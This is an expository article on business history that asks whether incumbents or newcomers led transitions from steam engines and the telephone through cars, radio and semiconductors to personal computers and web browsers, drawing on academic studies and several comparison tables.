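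A company deciding whether to enter a new market needs to know about the failures, but they matter less to someone forecasting who will lead a technology that is already spreading, because the most similar past cases also succeeded. Sood and Tellis partly avoid the problem of leaving out failures by including technologies that never got beyond a niche, though all seven of their markets are large and successful.

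Most of the products are also things people buy for a home or office, and few are factory machinery, software or services. Abel included industrial products and still found that first entrants rarely kept their lead, so that result may hold more widely. There is less reason to assume that the even split in first sales also holds more widely.

Only a few of the products on Chandy and Tellis's full list are closely tied to technologies that changed the whole economy. The clearest examples are the incandescent lamp, the telephone, the gasoline car and the desktop computer. A small company was the first to sell each one. Four cases are too few for a useful percentage, but they fit the idea that newcomers are most likely to sell first when the underlying technology is new.

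Keeping the lead may be especially hard with a general-purpose technology, because the technology keeps improving long after the first sale. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found in data on 36 product categories that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later versions of the technology were much better than the early ones. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared more about quality, and better where customers cared more about variety. A later entrant can build around the improved technology from the start, while the pioneer may already have paid for factories and designs suited to the old version.

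The agreement between the counts is weaker evidence than it looks. Gerard Tellis co-authored three of them and Peter Golder two, and some products, such as the dishwasher and the personal computer, appear in more than one. A mistake in how these researchers identify first sellers could affect several results.

The counts are also getting old, since the latest product on Chandy and Tellis's list is high-definition television, first sold in 1998. Rosenzweig, Tellis and Mazursky (2015), in *Where Does Innovation Start*, assembled a larger set of 180 innovations from 1900 to 1999, but asked whether the ideas came from customers, users or inventors. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of incumbents and newcomers on a similar scale, so web search, social networks and the smartphone are missing from the counts.

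## Who led the transitions from steam power to radio?

Most of the products in these counts depended on a bigger technology that somebody else had built. A toaster maker, for example, needed its customers to have electricity but didn't compete to supply it. There are far fewer of these bigger technologies, and historians have mostly studied them one at a time. Most lists of general-purpose technologies include steam and electricity but not the telephone, the automobile or radio. Those three still reshaped large parts of the economy, and their early companies are well documented.

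The table uses roles similar to those Golder and Tellis defined, except that the later leader is the company that led about 20 years after the first sale. Radio has two rows because different companies led in wireless telegraphy and in home receivers.

| Transition | Inventor | First seller | Early leader | Leader about 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Watt's engine) | James Watt | Boulton and Watt, 1775 | Boulton and Watt | Boulton and Watt |
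| Incandescent light and power | Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and others | Edison's companies, 1880 | Edison's companies | General Electric |
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell | Bell and his backers, 1877 | The Bell companies, after a contest with Western Union | The Bell companies |
| Automobile (United States) | Karl Benz and others in Europe | Duryea Motor Wagon Company, 1896 | Locomobile, then Olds Motor Works | Ford |
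| Wireless telegraphy | Guglielmo Marconi | Marconi's company, late 1890s | Marconi's companies | Marconi's companies, then RCA in the United States |
| Home radio (United States) | Reginald Fessenden, Lee de Forest and others | Small makers supplying hobbyists, by 1920 | RCA, then Atwater Kent | Philco in sets sold, RCA in patents |

Several of these entries are debatable, especially where a newcomer merged with an established company.

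### Steam engines

The earliest steam engines pumped water out of mines. Thomas Savery patented one in the late 1690s, but it could raise water only about 20 feet by suction. Thomas Newcomen overcame that limit in the early 1710s with a piston and a rocking beam. The two men shared the patent rights, and after Savery died in 1715 a group of investors licensed the rights for as much as £350 a year. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) counts about 100 engines built before the patent expired in 1733, or roughly 4 a year. Over the next four decades builders put up 442 more, or 11 a year.

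By then no company dominated. Local millwrights usually assembled the engines and ordered the cylinders from one of the few ironworks that could cast them.

Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, realized that Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke. In his own engine the steam condensed in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. He patented the idea in 1769 and later partnered with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham maker of metal goods. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), the engineer John Smeaton found that Watt's design needed 8.8 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, half as much as Smeaton's own best Newcomen engine.

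Nuvolari and colleagues find that builders put up 616 Newcomen engines and 479 Boulton and Watt engines between 1775 and 1800, so the new design made up 44 percent of the combined total. Another historian puts the Boulton and Watt total at 449. These later counts contradict an older history, reproduced by the Hopkin Thomas Project, in which Boulton and Watt had a monopoly and built practically all of Britain's engines before 1800.

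Newcomen engines kept selling because their fuel was often nearly free. Boulton and Watt charged many customers a third of what the engine saved on coal, which was a poor bargain for a mine owner with coal on site. Where coal was expensive, Watt engines spread quickly. In the average county with enough engines to measure, Watt engines took 18 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their estimated eventual number, while Newcomen engines took 68.

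Some of that speed came from Boulton's salesmanship. Local builders mostly served their own areas, while Boulton and Watt set out to supply the whole country. They gave distant customers manuals for putting up and running the engines, and used the Albion Mills in London to show the engines to breweries and other businesses that had made little use of steam.

The builders of the older engines also improved them. In the early 1790s Francis Thompson and the firm of Bateman and Sherratt found ways to steady the motion of Newcomen engines so that they could drive cotton machinery. James Pickard had patented the crank with a flywheel, the best way to turn an engine's back-and-forth motion into rotation. Watt had to design a special gear to avoid the patent, which expired in 1794.

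The condenser patent was the deciding asset, though it was worth much more with Boulton's money and marketing behind it. Boulton and Watt built far more engines than any other single company, but the established trade as a whole sold more engines of the older design. The newcomer therefore led only if companies are compared individually. The partnership was also new only in a limited sense, since Boulton already had a manufacturing business. If the transition began with Newcomen, steam displaced the water wheel or the horse, and the millwrights were incumbents who successfully adopted the new technology.

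### Electric light and power

Gas companies had been lighting streets and homes for decades when electric light went on sale in the late 1870s. The first electric lights to sell widely were arc lamps, which were too bright for homes but suited streets and large halls. Charles Brush of Cleveland was the leading American supplier at first. Thomson-Houston of Massachusetts overtook him during the 1880s and bought his business in 1889.

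Edison produced a practical incandescent lamp in 1879, at about the same time as Joseph Swan in England. In his foreword to Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* (1949), the physicist Karl Compton, who had once worked for Edison, described Edison's lamp as one link in a chain of inventions that went back to Volta and Faraday. Edison's larger contribution was a complete system of generators, underground cables, meters and lamps, designed to compete with gas on price.

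The gas companies already had the customers and the right to dig up streets, but they had no experience with generators or wiring. They kept gas lighting competitive into the 1900s by cutting prices and adopting the Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame. They also sold more gas for cooking and heating, and many bought or merged with local electric companies. The industry survived, but no gas company became a leading maker of electrical equipment.

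Edison's more dangerous rival was George Westinghouse, who had made his fortune from air brakes for trains. Edison used direct current, which could serve customers only within about a mile of the power station. Westinghouse bought rights to European transformer patents and to Nikola Tesla's motor, and in 1886 began selling alternating current, which could travel much farther. His technology won, but his company never became the largest in the industry, although popular accounts such as CliffsNotes' *Technology and Business* say Westinghouse won the "battle of the currents."

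In 1892 Edison's main company, Edison General Electric, merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. Thomson-Houston was strong in arc lighting and already sold alternating-current equipment. Edison General Electric held the lamp patent, which the federal courts upheld in 1891 and 1892, although it expired in 1894. Thomson-Houston's managers took charge of the new company, and Edison soon had little to do with it. In 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to share patents because each needed some of the other's.

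Companies took the lead in electrical equipment by combining patents with factories that could supply a whole system. Edison's lamp patent could not have secured that lead alone, because it covered only one part of the system and had only two years left when the litigation over it ended.

Edison, Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse were all newcomers relative to the gas industry, so General Electric's lead counts as a win for newcomers. But if arc lighting is the previous generation, Thomson-Houston was an incumbent, and General Electric was a merger of an incumbent and a newcomer that the incumbent's managers ended up running. Either reading is reasonable, because arc lamps were electric but served different customers from the gas lamps that Edison set out to replace.

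### The telephone

Bell applied for his first telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention. Bell's chief backer was Gardiner Hubbard, a Boston lawyer who soon became his father-in-law. They began leasing telephones in 1877 with very little money. When the backers incorporated the Bell Telephone Company in Massachusetts in 1878, only $50,000 of its $450,000 in capital was new cash, according to History of Computer Communications.

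The incumbent was Western Union, which dominated the telegraph. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Western Union's president, William Orton, made the worst decision in American business history in late 1876, when he turned down an offer to buy all of Bell's patents for $100,000. The scornful internal memo often quoted as proof is a fabrication, which Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces to an engineering journal of 1968. It is supposedly addressed to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, a job that Depew, a railroad lawyer, never held.

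The evidence for the offer is mixed. The $100,000 figure comes only from Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant, who recalled it nearly 40 years later. Hochfelder (2002) compared the two sides' archives in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*. Hubbard's letters suggest that he negotiated with Western Union on and off from October 1876 to December 1877, but the letterbooks of Western Union's presidents mention no negotiations before February 1878. Hochfelder also doubts the common explanation that Orton refused because he hated Hubbard, since the two men dined together.

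Depew did receive an offer. In a 1924 memoir, he recalled that Hubbard offered him one-sixth of the invention for $10,000, which valued the whole at $60,000. Orton talked him out of it, saying that Western Union owned Gray's patent and could take the business away from Bell. Depew's memory may be unreliable too, because he dated the conversation to 1876, but Western Union apparently didn't buy Gray's patent until 1877.

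Even so, the conversation fits what Western Union did next. It bought patents from Gray and another inventor, Amos Dolbear, and hired Edison to design a better telephone. Under an agreement of May 31, 1878, in the Edison Papers, it paid Edison $6,000 a year for 17 years for his telephone patents, a total of $102,000, which is slightly more than the price Orton had supposedly refused to pay Bell. Orton probably passed up a chance to buy Bell's patents, but he saw enough value in the telephone to spend heavily on competing ones.

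Bell's company sued Western Union for patent infringement in 1878, and they settled in November 1879. Western Union accepted Bell's patents and left the telephone business. In return, the Bell company bought Western Union's telephone network and promised to stay out of the telegraph business and to pay it 20 percent of telephone rentals for 17 years.

Historians have usually taken the settlement as an admission that Western Union would have lost in court. Hochfelder points out that the same documents also describe Western Union's patents as strong. As late as that summer, its new president, Norvin Green, was demanding at least an equal share of a joint company. But the financier Jay Gould had just started a competing telegraph company, and its managers and Bell's were discussing an alliance. Settling kept Bell away from Gould and protected Western Union's main source of income.

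The telephone also looked like a poor substitute for the telegraph. In 1878 its range was about 20 miles, as John notes in *Telephomania* (2005), while Western Union's best customers sent short business messages between distant cities. Bell's successors eventually competed for those customers. By about 1940, some 60 years later, a three-minute call between New York and San Francisco cost slightly less than a 20-word telegram and a reply of the same length. The telephone business that Western Union gave up in 1879 proved very valuable, but the company's telegraph business stayed profitable for decades.

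The settlement left the Bell companies with a near-monopoly protected by patents. The Supreme Court upheld the two most important patents in 1888, and they expired in 1893 and 1894. Hubbard had warned in 1884 that high charges were making the company unpopular and would bring in competitors as soon as the patents ran out. Independent companies did enter. Broadband Breakfast reports that by 1910 AT&T, by then the parent of the Bell companies, had seen its share of telephones fall to about half. Its share recovered to 80 or 90 percent by the 1920s.

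Patents therefore explain Bell's lead for the first 17 years, but not why it stayed ahead afterward. By 1894 its licensees had exchanges and wires in the big cities. John argues that these local companies did much of the important work, including winning permission to string or bury wires, fending off unfavorable rate laws and finding ways to route calls. An entrant in 1895 could copy Bell's telephone much more easily than its New York network.

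The telephone was the clearest win for a newcomer among the five transitions, although Western Union, the incumbent, shared in the profits. Western Union also owned a third of Western Electric, an equipment maker, and sold that stake in 1881. Western Electric then became the Bell companies' main manufacturer, so Bell acquired some of its production skill from the telegraph industry.

### The automobile

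European inventors built the first practical gasoline cars in the 1880s, but the American industry has the best records of who entered and where they came from. A patent might have determined who led this industry too. George Selden, a lawyer, had a US patent on the gasoline car, and most of the leading manufacturers paid royalties on it. Henry Ford refused, and in 1911 an appeals court ruled that his cars didn't infringe the patent. After that, no company could use a basic patent to keep others out.

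Makers of carriages and bicycles had useful skills and sales networks, and many of them tried to build cars. Others waited, or made bodies and parts for car companies. Klepper (2003), in *The Geography of Organizational Knowledge*, traced the origins of all 725 companies that entered the American industry from 1895 to 1966:

| Origin | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diversifying from another industry | 120 | 17% |
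| Founded by the head of a company in another industry | 108 | 15% |
| Spinoff from a car company | 145 | 20% |
| New, with no such background | 352 | 49% |

Of the 228 companies in the first two groups, 58 got their experience from carriages and wagons, the most common source, and another 24 from bicycles.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *The fates of de novo and de alio producers* (Carroll, Bigelow and colleagues, 1996), companies that diversified into cars outlasted new ones, and their advantage was greatest early on. Bicycle and carriage makers did better than engine makers. Carroll and colleagues had expected engine makers to do best, since an engine is the hardest part of a car to build, and the paper had no good explanation for the result. Perhaps knowing how to sell and assemble vehicles mattered more than knowing how to build engines, which a car maker could buy.

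Klepper's results look different because he separates new companies by their founders' experience. Nearly 60 percent of the new companies had inexperienced founders, and these pulled down the average for new companies as a whole. His estimates give each group's yearly risk of leaving the industry, compared with inexperienced new companies of the same age that entered in the same period:

| Origin | Yearly risk of exit |
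|---|---|
| Spinoffs in the Detroit area | 70% lower |
| Diversified from carriages, bicycles or engines | 57% lower |
| Founded by the head of a carriage, bicycle or engine company | 54% lower |
| Founded by the head of a company in another industry | 41% lower |
| Spinoffs elsewhere | 34% lower |
| Diversified from another industry | 32% lower |

So both findings can be right. Carriage makers had much better prospects than typical start-ups and somewhat better prospects than spinoffs in New York or Ohio, but spinoffs around Detroit did better still.

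Detroit had no car makers until Olds Motor Works began production there in 1901. Olds soon needed more parts than it could make, so it ordered engines from local suppliers. Of these suppliers, Leland and Faulconer then helped build up Cadillac, the Dodge brothers helped build up Ford, and a third provided Buick's first funding. People who left Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick founded 22 more car companies, and those companies gave rise to another 18. By 1915, companies in the Detroit area produced 13 of the country's 15 leading makes of car.

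Klepper argues that founders learned how to run a car company by working at a good one. Spinoffs from longer-lasting companies lasted longer themselves, and most of the Detroit advantage disappears once he accounts for the parents' success. The founders had usually been the head or chief designer of the parent company, so they had seen how the whole business worked.

Other explanations are hard to rule out. Klepper concedes that good companies may have hired people who would have succeeded anywhere. Detroit's spinoffs also had more money. In his slides *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper reports that 17 percent of them started with more than $300,000, compared with 4 percent of spinoffs elsewhere. Investors may have backed them because of where the founders had worked, in which case money was part of how the advantage passed from parent to spinoff.

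The slides list Locomobile, Olds, Cadillac and Jeffery, a former bicycle maker, as the early leaders in cars. Most of the companies that later joined the top ten were spinoffs. Klepper suggests that experience in related industries helped less in cars because the factories were much larger than a carriage maker's and the technology changed much faster. Radio makers, by contrast, already had most of the skills needed to make televisions and consistently beat new companies. He calls the comparison a conjecture because he had little information on how companies in either industry organized their work.

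By 1911 Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of American cars, and in the 1920s more than 60 percent. Ford stood out for its method of mass-producing one cheap model, a method no carriage or bicycle company had before.

Ford Motor Company counts as a spinoff rather than a start-up under Klepper's rule, which looks at whether a founder had previously started or worked for a car company. Henry Ford had already helped to found two, and the second became Cadillac after he left. Chrysler appeared in 1924, when a former president of Buick reorganized two struggling companies. Klepper treats it as a continuation of one of them, Maxwell-Briscoe, which dated from 1904, though one could also call it a spinoff from General Motors.

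General Motors is the hardest case to classify. The company was a newcomer that had never sold a carriage, but its founder, William Durant, came from the carriage industry. He had made his fortune as a co-owner of one of the country's largest carriage makers, and he used his money and sales experience to rescue Buick. In 1908 he formed General Motors by combining existing car companies, beginning with Buick. Studebaker, formerly a leading wagon maker, is a simpler example of an incumbent that succeeded. It started by selling another company's cars, later bought that company, and became one of the ten largest car makers.

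### Radio

Heinrich Hertz sent and detected radio waves in his laboratory in 1887, and by 1896 Marconi had received a message over two miles, according to the chronology in Maclaurin's book. Marconi's company sold wireless telegraphy mainly to ships, which the cable companies couldn't reach, so it had little competition from them at first. By 1912 its American branch handled most US commercial ship-to-shore traffic.

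Sending speech by radio required better equipment, and different companies came to own the necessary patents. Lee de Forest invented the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify a weak signal. AT&T bought rights to it because it needed an amplifier for long-distance telephone lines and because radio might one day compete with them. In 1915 AT&T sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. General Electric had a powerful transmitter and improved vacuum tubes. Marconi's company owned an earlier tube patent, and in 1916 a court found that the triode infringed it. But Marconi's company couldn't legally make triodes either, because de Forest's patent covered them.

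The US Navy got around the problem during the First World War by protecting its suppliers from patent claims. After the war, Marconi's company tried to buy exclusive rights to General Electric's transmitter. Navy officers objected to giving a British-controlled company such a strong position. General Electric instead created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919, and RCA took over Marconi's American business. AT&T and Westinghouse soon joined, contributing patents in return for RCA shares and rights to use the others' inventions.

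The partners had mostly expected to sell point-to-point messages. Then Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from Pittsburgh in November 1920, and within two years people were rushing to buy home receivers. RCA sold sets that General Electric and Westinghouse made. AT&T ran a station in New York but sold it to RCA in 1926 and returned to carrying other people's signals on its telephone lines.

The patent pool made RCA powerful but did not keep it first in sales. Atwater Kent, which had made ignition systems for cars, sold more sets than RCA in the mid-1920s. From 1927 RCA licensed its patents widely and collected royalties from its competitors. Philco, a battery maker that entered in the late 1920s, became the largest seller of sets in the 1930s. Klepper reports that 16 companies had more than 90 percent of sales in 1940, and describes RCA as the industry's main innovator. Twenty years after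 broadcasting began, RCA therefore led in patents and Philco in sets sold. Atwater Kent and Philco were both diversifying entrants that already had factories and dealers and could license the technology.

RCA fits at least three categories. It was legally a new company. Its business began with a purchase from Marconi, which had been a newcomer 20 years earlier but was the incumbent in wireless by 1919. RCA's owners were large companies from neighboring industries, so in Agarwal and colleagues' scheme it is closest to an incumbent-backed venture. Its classification also changes over time, because a 1932 antitrust settlement made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares.

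In Britain, long-distance radio service from Marconi, the newcomer, became so cheap in the late 1920s that it threatened the undersea cable companies. In 1929 the British government arranged a merger of the two businesses, and the combined company later took the name Cable & Wireless. A count of surviving companies would show no independent winner, although competition from radio had forced the cable companies into the merger.

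## Who led the transitions from the transistor to the smartphone?

RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and Philco were prominent in radio and also made vacuum tubes. The transistor, which amplified signals in a small piece of solid material, made these companies the incumbents. Later winners became incumbents too. IBM won in mainframe computers and then faced the personal computer, and Microsoft won in personal computers and then faced the Internet.

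The table uses the same roles as the table of earlier transitions and adds the asset that seems to have mattered most, which is a matter of judgment. The Internet has three rows because different companies led in browsers, search and retailing.

| Transition | Inventor | First seller | Early leader | Leader about 20 years later | Deciding asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Bell Labs | Tube makers, from about 1951 | Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments | Skill with silicon |
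| Integrated circuit | Texas Instruments and Fairchild | The same two, 1960–61 | Fairchild | Texas Instruments | Manufacturing process |
| Mainframe computer | University of Pennsylvania and others | Remington Rand, 1951 | IBM | IBM | Business customers and sales force |
| Personal computer | Xerox, MITS and others | MITS, 1975 | Tandy and Apple, then IBM | Compaq in machines, Microsoft and Intel in standards | Control of the operating system and processor |
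| Web browser | CERN and the University of Illinois | Netscape and others, 1994 | Netscape | Google | Distribution through another popular product |
| Web search | Universities and start-ups | Several start-ups, mid-1990s | Yahoo | Google | Better results, then advertising |
| Online retail (United States) | No single inventor | Small shops, early 1990s | Amazon | Amazon | Warehouses and delivery |
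| Smartphone | IBM | IBM and BellSouth, 1994 | Nokia | Samsung in phones sold, Apple in profit, Google in software | An operating system with many apps |

### Transistors and integrated circuits

Physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, built the first working transistor in December 1947. AT&T patented it but offered licenses to other companies for $25,000 each. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, 40 companies that had paid the fee sent more than 100 people to a nine-day course in April 1952 that included a visit to AT&T's transistor factory. General Electric and RCA took part, as did Texas Instruments, which was then small.

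AT&T had legal and commercial reasons to share the transistor. The US government had sued it in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment, and PBS (1999) reports that Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs, wanted to show that it shared its inventions willingly. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, describe the licensing as a bet that other companies' improvements would be worth more to AT&T's telephone business than the revenue it gave up.

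The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license 7,820 patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Klepper (2007) notes in *Silicon Valley* that AT&T agreed under antitrust pressure to make transistors only for its own use. Its absence from the list of leading sellers is therefore weak evidence about how inventors do in open competition.

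*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the decree's effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Citations rose by 17 percent in the first five years, and more than two-thirds of the increase came from small or young companies and individual inventors. Transistor patents don't account for this increase, perhaps because AT&T had already been licensing them for years. But Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, believed that the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing allowed an independent semiconductor industry to get started.

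The free patents did little for competition in telephone equipment. Rivals could use them to copy Bell's telephones, but Bell's local telephone companies refused to connect any telephone that its own manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had not made.

The tube makers adopted the transistor early and did reasonably well for about a decade. Klepper gives shares of sales among North American companies that sold semiconductors to others:

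| Company | 1957 | 1966 | 1975 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tube makers combined | 29% | At least 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Texas Instruments | 20% | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Transitron | 12% | 3% | 0.5% | Left in 1986 |
| Motorola | Own use only | 12% | 8% | 17% |
| Fairchild | Founded that year | 13% | 9% | Sold in 1987 |
| Intel | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | 7% | 17% |

The table omits companies that made chips only for their own use. One of them, IBM, made more semiconductors in the 1970s and 1980s than any company listed.

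Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the tube makers' decline. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that the transistor destroyed the value of tube-making skills but suited the companies as a whole, which had large laboratories and built complete electronic systems. The companies also had government support. In 1959, Western Electric and eight tube makers received 78 percent of the government's research money for semiconductors, although they made only 37 percent of sales.

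As a customer, however, the government bought from any company that could supply what it needed. It bought almost half of the industry's output in 1959 and 1960, and newer suppliers made 69 percent of sales to the military in 1959. The military needed transistors that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which meant using silicon instead of the cheaper germanium. Texas Instruments, which had hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, began producing silicon transistors in 1954, two to three years before its competitors. The average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957, nearly ten times the price of a germanium one, to 86 cents by 1965.

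This is roughly the reverse of what disruption theory predicts, since Texas Instruments' first big customer for silicon was the most demanding in the market and paid high prices while Texas Instruments learned to make the product cheaply.

The next leaders came from a failed company that William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, had set up near San Francisco after leaving Bell Labs. He managed it badly, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a maker of cameras and instruments. They developed the planar process, a way of making transistors in large batches, and used it to put several transistors on one chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built an integrated circuit first, in 1958, but the industry eventually adopted Fairchild's process. In 1966 Fairchild had about 30 percent of the market for integrated circuits.

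Fairchild then lost many of its best people. Klepper identified 91 spinoffs from semiconductor companies through 1986, and 24 of them, including Intel and AMD, came from Fairchild. Founders often left because they disagreed with their employer about which technology to pursue, or because the company's owners knew little about semiconductors. By 1975, companies based in Silicon Valley had 43 percent of sales. Intel's founders had seen what the departures did to Fairchild, and they threatened trade-secret lawsuits against employees who wanted to start companies.

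Newcomers overtook the tube makers, but at first most of them were existing companies, such as the electronics firms Texas Instruments and Motorola. Only two of the early leaders, Transitron and Fairchild, were start-ups. Eight more companies had joined the leaders by 1975, and six of them were spinoffs.

In the 1980s Japanese companies such as NEC and Hitachi took the lead in world sales. They were large and diversified, like the American tube makers that had fallen behind. In 1989 an MIT commission called the American industry "too fragmented" and recommended consolidation. American companies recovered within a few years, helped by Intel's success in microprocessors, so a forecaster in 1989 who expected the next leaders to resemble the Japanese companies would have been wrong. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that no one industrial structure is best, and that leadership depends on how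 well companies' existing skills match what customers want at the time.

### Mainframe computers

IBM, the incumbent in office machines, started late in mainframe computers and still won. It leased the machines that businesses used to sort and count punched cards, and in 1952 the US government alleged that it owned more than 90 percent of those in the country. Electronic computers were developed outside IBM. Bresnahan points out that their designers wanted to do scientific and military calculations, and that nobody who understood office work took part. Meanwhile, IBM was spending most of its research money on mechanical equipment.

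Remington Rand, the first American company to sell a computer, was an incumbent too. It made typewriters and was IBM's main competitor in punched-card machines. It entered the computer business in 1950 by buying the company founded by Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, two of ENIAC's designers. Its Univac computer became famous after the 1952 election, but Remington Rand and its successor built only 46 of the original model.

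IBM built 19 of its first large scientific computer, the 701. It had more success with the 650, a smaller machine that worked with the punched cards its customers already used. IBM delivered the first 650 in 1954 and eventually made nearly 2,000. It also earned about $500 million during the 1950s building computers for the American air-defense system, and learned from that work how to mass-produce fast magnetic memory.

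By 1965 IBM had about 65 percent of the American computer market. Sperry Rand, formed by the 1955 merger of Remington Rand and Sperry, had about 12 percent. IBM's revenue grew from roughly $300 million in 1951 to more than $8 billion in 1971.

Bresnahan attributes IBM's victory in business computers to its knowledge of its customers. Companies with very different skills competed to sell computers to businesses, and at first none of them knew what a good business computer would look like. IBM's salespeople learned what customers were trying to do, and they had real influence over what its engineers built. General Electric and RCA probably knew more about electronics than IBM, but both left the computer business in the early 1970s after heavy losses.

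IBM also had little to gain by protecting its old machines, because its customers rented them and could return them to lease a computer from a competitor. Gilbert and Newbery expected an incumbent to move first in a similar situation, because its old profits were at risk whatever it did.

In 1964 IBM replaced its own products again, with System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. Bresnahan and colleagues report that the managers of all the existing computer lines opposed the plan. Senior managers went ahead, at a cost of about $5 billion. For more than two decades, System/360 and its successors brought in more revenue than any other line of computers.

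IBM's advantage did not extend to minicomputers, smaller machines used mainly by scientists and engineers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a start-up founded in 1957 by two engineers from MIT, came to lead that market. IBM responded with the 4300 series. To satisfy its mainframe division, it made the machines partly compatible with mainframes and priced them above DEC's. Most of the customers it hoped to win chose competitors' machines.

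### Personal computers

There is much truth in the popular story that Xerox invented the modern personal computer and let Apple make the money. By 1973 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory had built the Alto, which had a mouse, a graphical screen and a network connection. Xerox made about 2,000 of them, mostly for its own staff and universities. It didn't sell a commercial successor, the Star, until 1981, at $16,595 per workstation. Steve Jobs of Apple had seen the laboratory's work in 1979, under a deal that let Xerox buy about $1 million of Apple's shares. Apple's Macintosh, which used many of the same ideas, went on sale in 1984 for $2,495.

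But Xerox did profit from the laser printer. Xerox engineer Gary Starkweather developed it by modifying a copier, and the company began selling a large model in 1977. The business grew to billions of dollars a year and repaid the laboratory's costs many times over. Xerox already leased copiers to large offices, and its staff could sell and repair big printers in much the same way, but they had little experience selling computers. Even in printers, Xerox did best with large machines, and Hewlett-Packard took the lead in desktop printers after 1984 with a model built around a Canon mechanism.

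Small companies and a retailer opened the market for personal computers. MITS sold its first kits in 1975. Two years later Apple and Tandy, which owned the Radio Shack stores, began selling complete machines, and at first Tandy sold more. None of them knew what most customers would use a computer for. Bresnahan quotes a press release in which Apple suggested games, household budgets and, with future add-ons, controlling the heating and burglar alarm. Outside programmers made the machines useful in offices by writing VisiCalc, a spreadsheet, and WordStar, a word processor. Apple's sales reached about $118 million in 1980.

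Office users were IBM's customers, so IBM took an interest in personal computers. Its managers blamed the failure of the 4300 on compromises between divisions, and gave a separate group in Florida about a year to produce one. IBM's usual methods might have taken two or three years. The group bought its processor from Intel and sold the machine through outside retailers, including Sears. It first tried to get the leading operating system, CP/M, but its owner was afraid of revealing secrets to IBM. The group then turned to Microsoft, which had 32 employees and bought a CP/M imitation from another company to fill the order.

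IBM led the personal computer market for several years. Its PC went on sale in August 1981 and quickly became the standard design. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the PC group had kept its official sales forecast to about 200,000 machines so that others at IBM would find it believable. The first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC business had revenue of more than $4 billion, compared with Apple's $1.5 billion, and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

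Bresnahan and colleagues disagree with the common criticism that IBM was foolish to buy the PC's operating system and processor from outsiders. Apple and others were preparing business computers of their own, and another standard might have taken hold by the time IBM had designed every part itself. That was a good reason to buy the parts, but a weaker reason to let Microsoft sell the same operating system to IBM's competitors, which made close copies of the PC possible.

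Compaq, founded in 1982 by three former Texas Instruments managers, was the most successful maker of such copies. IBM ended the independence of its PC group in early 1985, after the conflicts over its reputation with mainframe customers. In 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's newest processor before IBM did. IBM then tried to move the market to a new design it controlled, but too few buyers followed. Compaq became the largest seller of personal computers in 1994, and in 2005 IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

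By the mid-1990s most buyers cared more about whether a computer ran Windows than about who had made it, which helped Microsoft and Intel earn more than the computer maker Compaq. In 1995 Compaq earned about $0.8 billion on sales of $14.8 billion. Microsoft earned almost twice as much on sales of only $5.9 billion, and Intel earned $3.6 billion on sales of $16.2 billion. Judged by computers sold, Compaq was the leader 20 years after MITS, but Microsoft and Intel had more power over the industry.

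Microsoft and Intel were both newcomers to computers. Microsoft started in 1975 by writing software for the MITS machine. Intel, which made the machine's processor, was already a semiconductor company and had begun with memory chips.

### The Internet

No company owned the basic technology of the Internet. The US Defense Department paid for the first network in 1969, and universities and research institutes spent two decades extending it. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which later made it free for anyone to use. In 1993 a group at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the first widely popular browser to show pictures and text on the same page.

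Large companies had tried for years to build something similar. Bresnahan describes home-banking systems from Citibank and other banks, and news services that publishers developed with AT&T or IBM. Few people used them. AOL attracted more users, and Microsoft planned to compete with it through MSN, but both were closed systems in which a business needed a contract to reach customers.

In April 1995 Bill Gates wrote to colleagues about a demonstration in which someone tracked a package on FedEx's website. FedEx had simply put up the page, whereas MSN would have required negotiations and considerable work. Gates saw the problem clearly before MSN launched, so a lack of foresight can't explain what Microsoft did later.

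Netscape, founded in 1994 with several of Mosaic's programmers, soon had about 80 percent of the browser market. Its revenue rose from $85 million in 1995 to $534 million in 1997. Microsoft gave away its own browser and included it with Windows. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in 1998, and by 2002 Microsoft's share was above 90 percent. But Microsoft's browser improved slowly after the company put its Windows group in charge of it. Google introduced Chrome in 2008 and promoted it on its search page, and by 2012 more people were using Chrome than Microsoft's browser.

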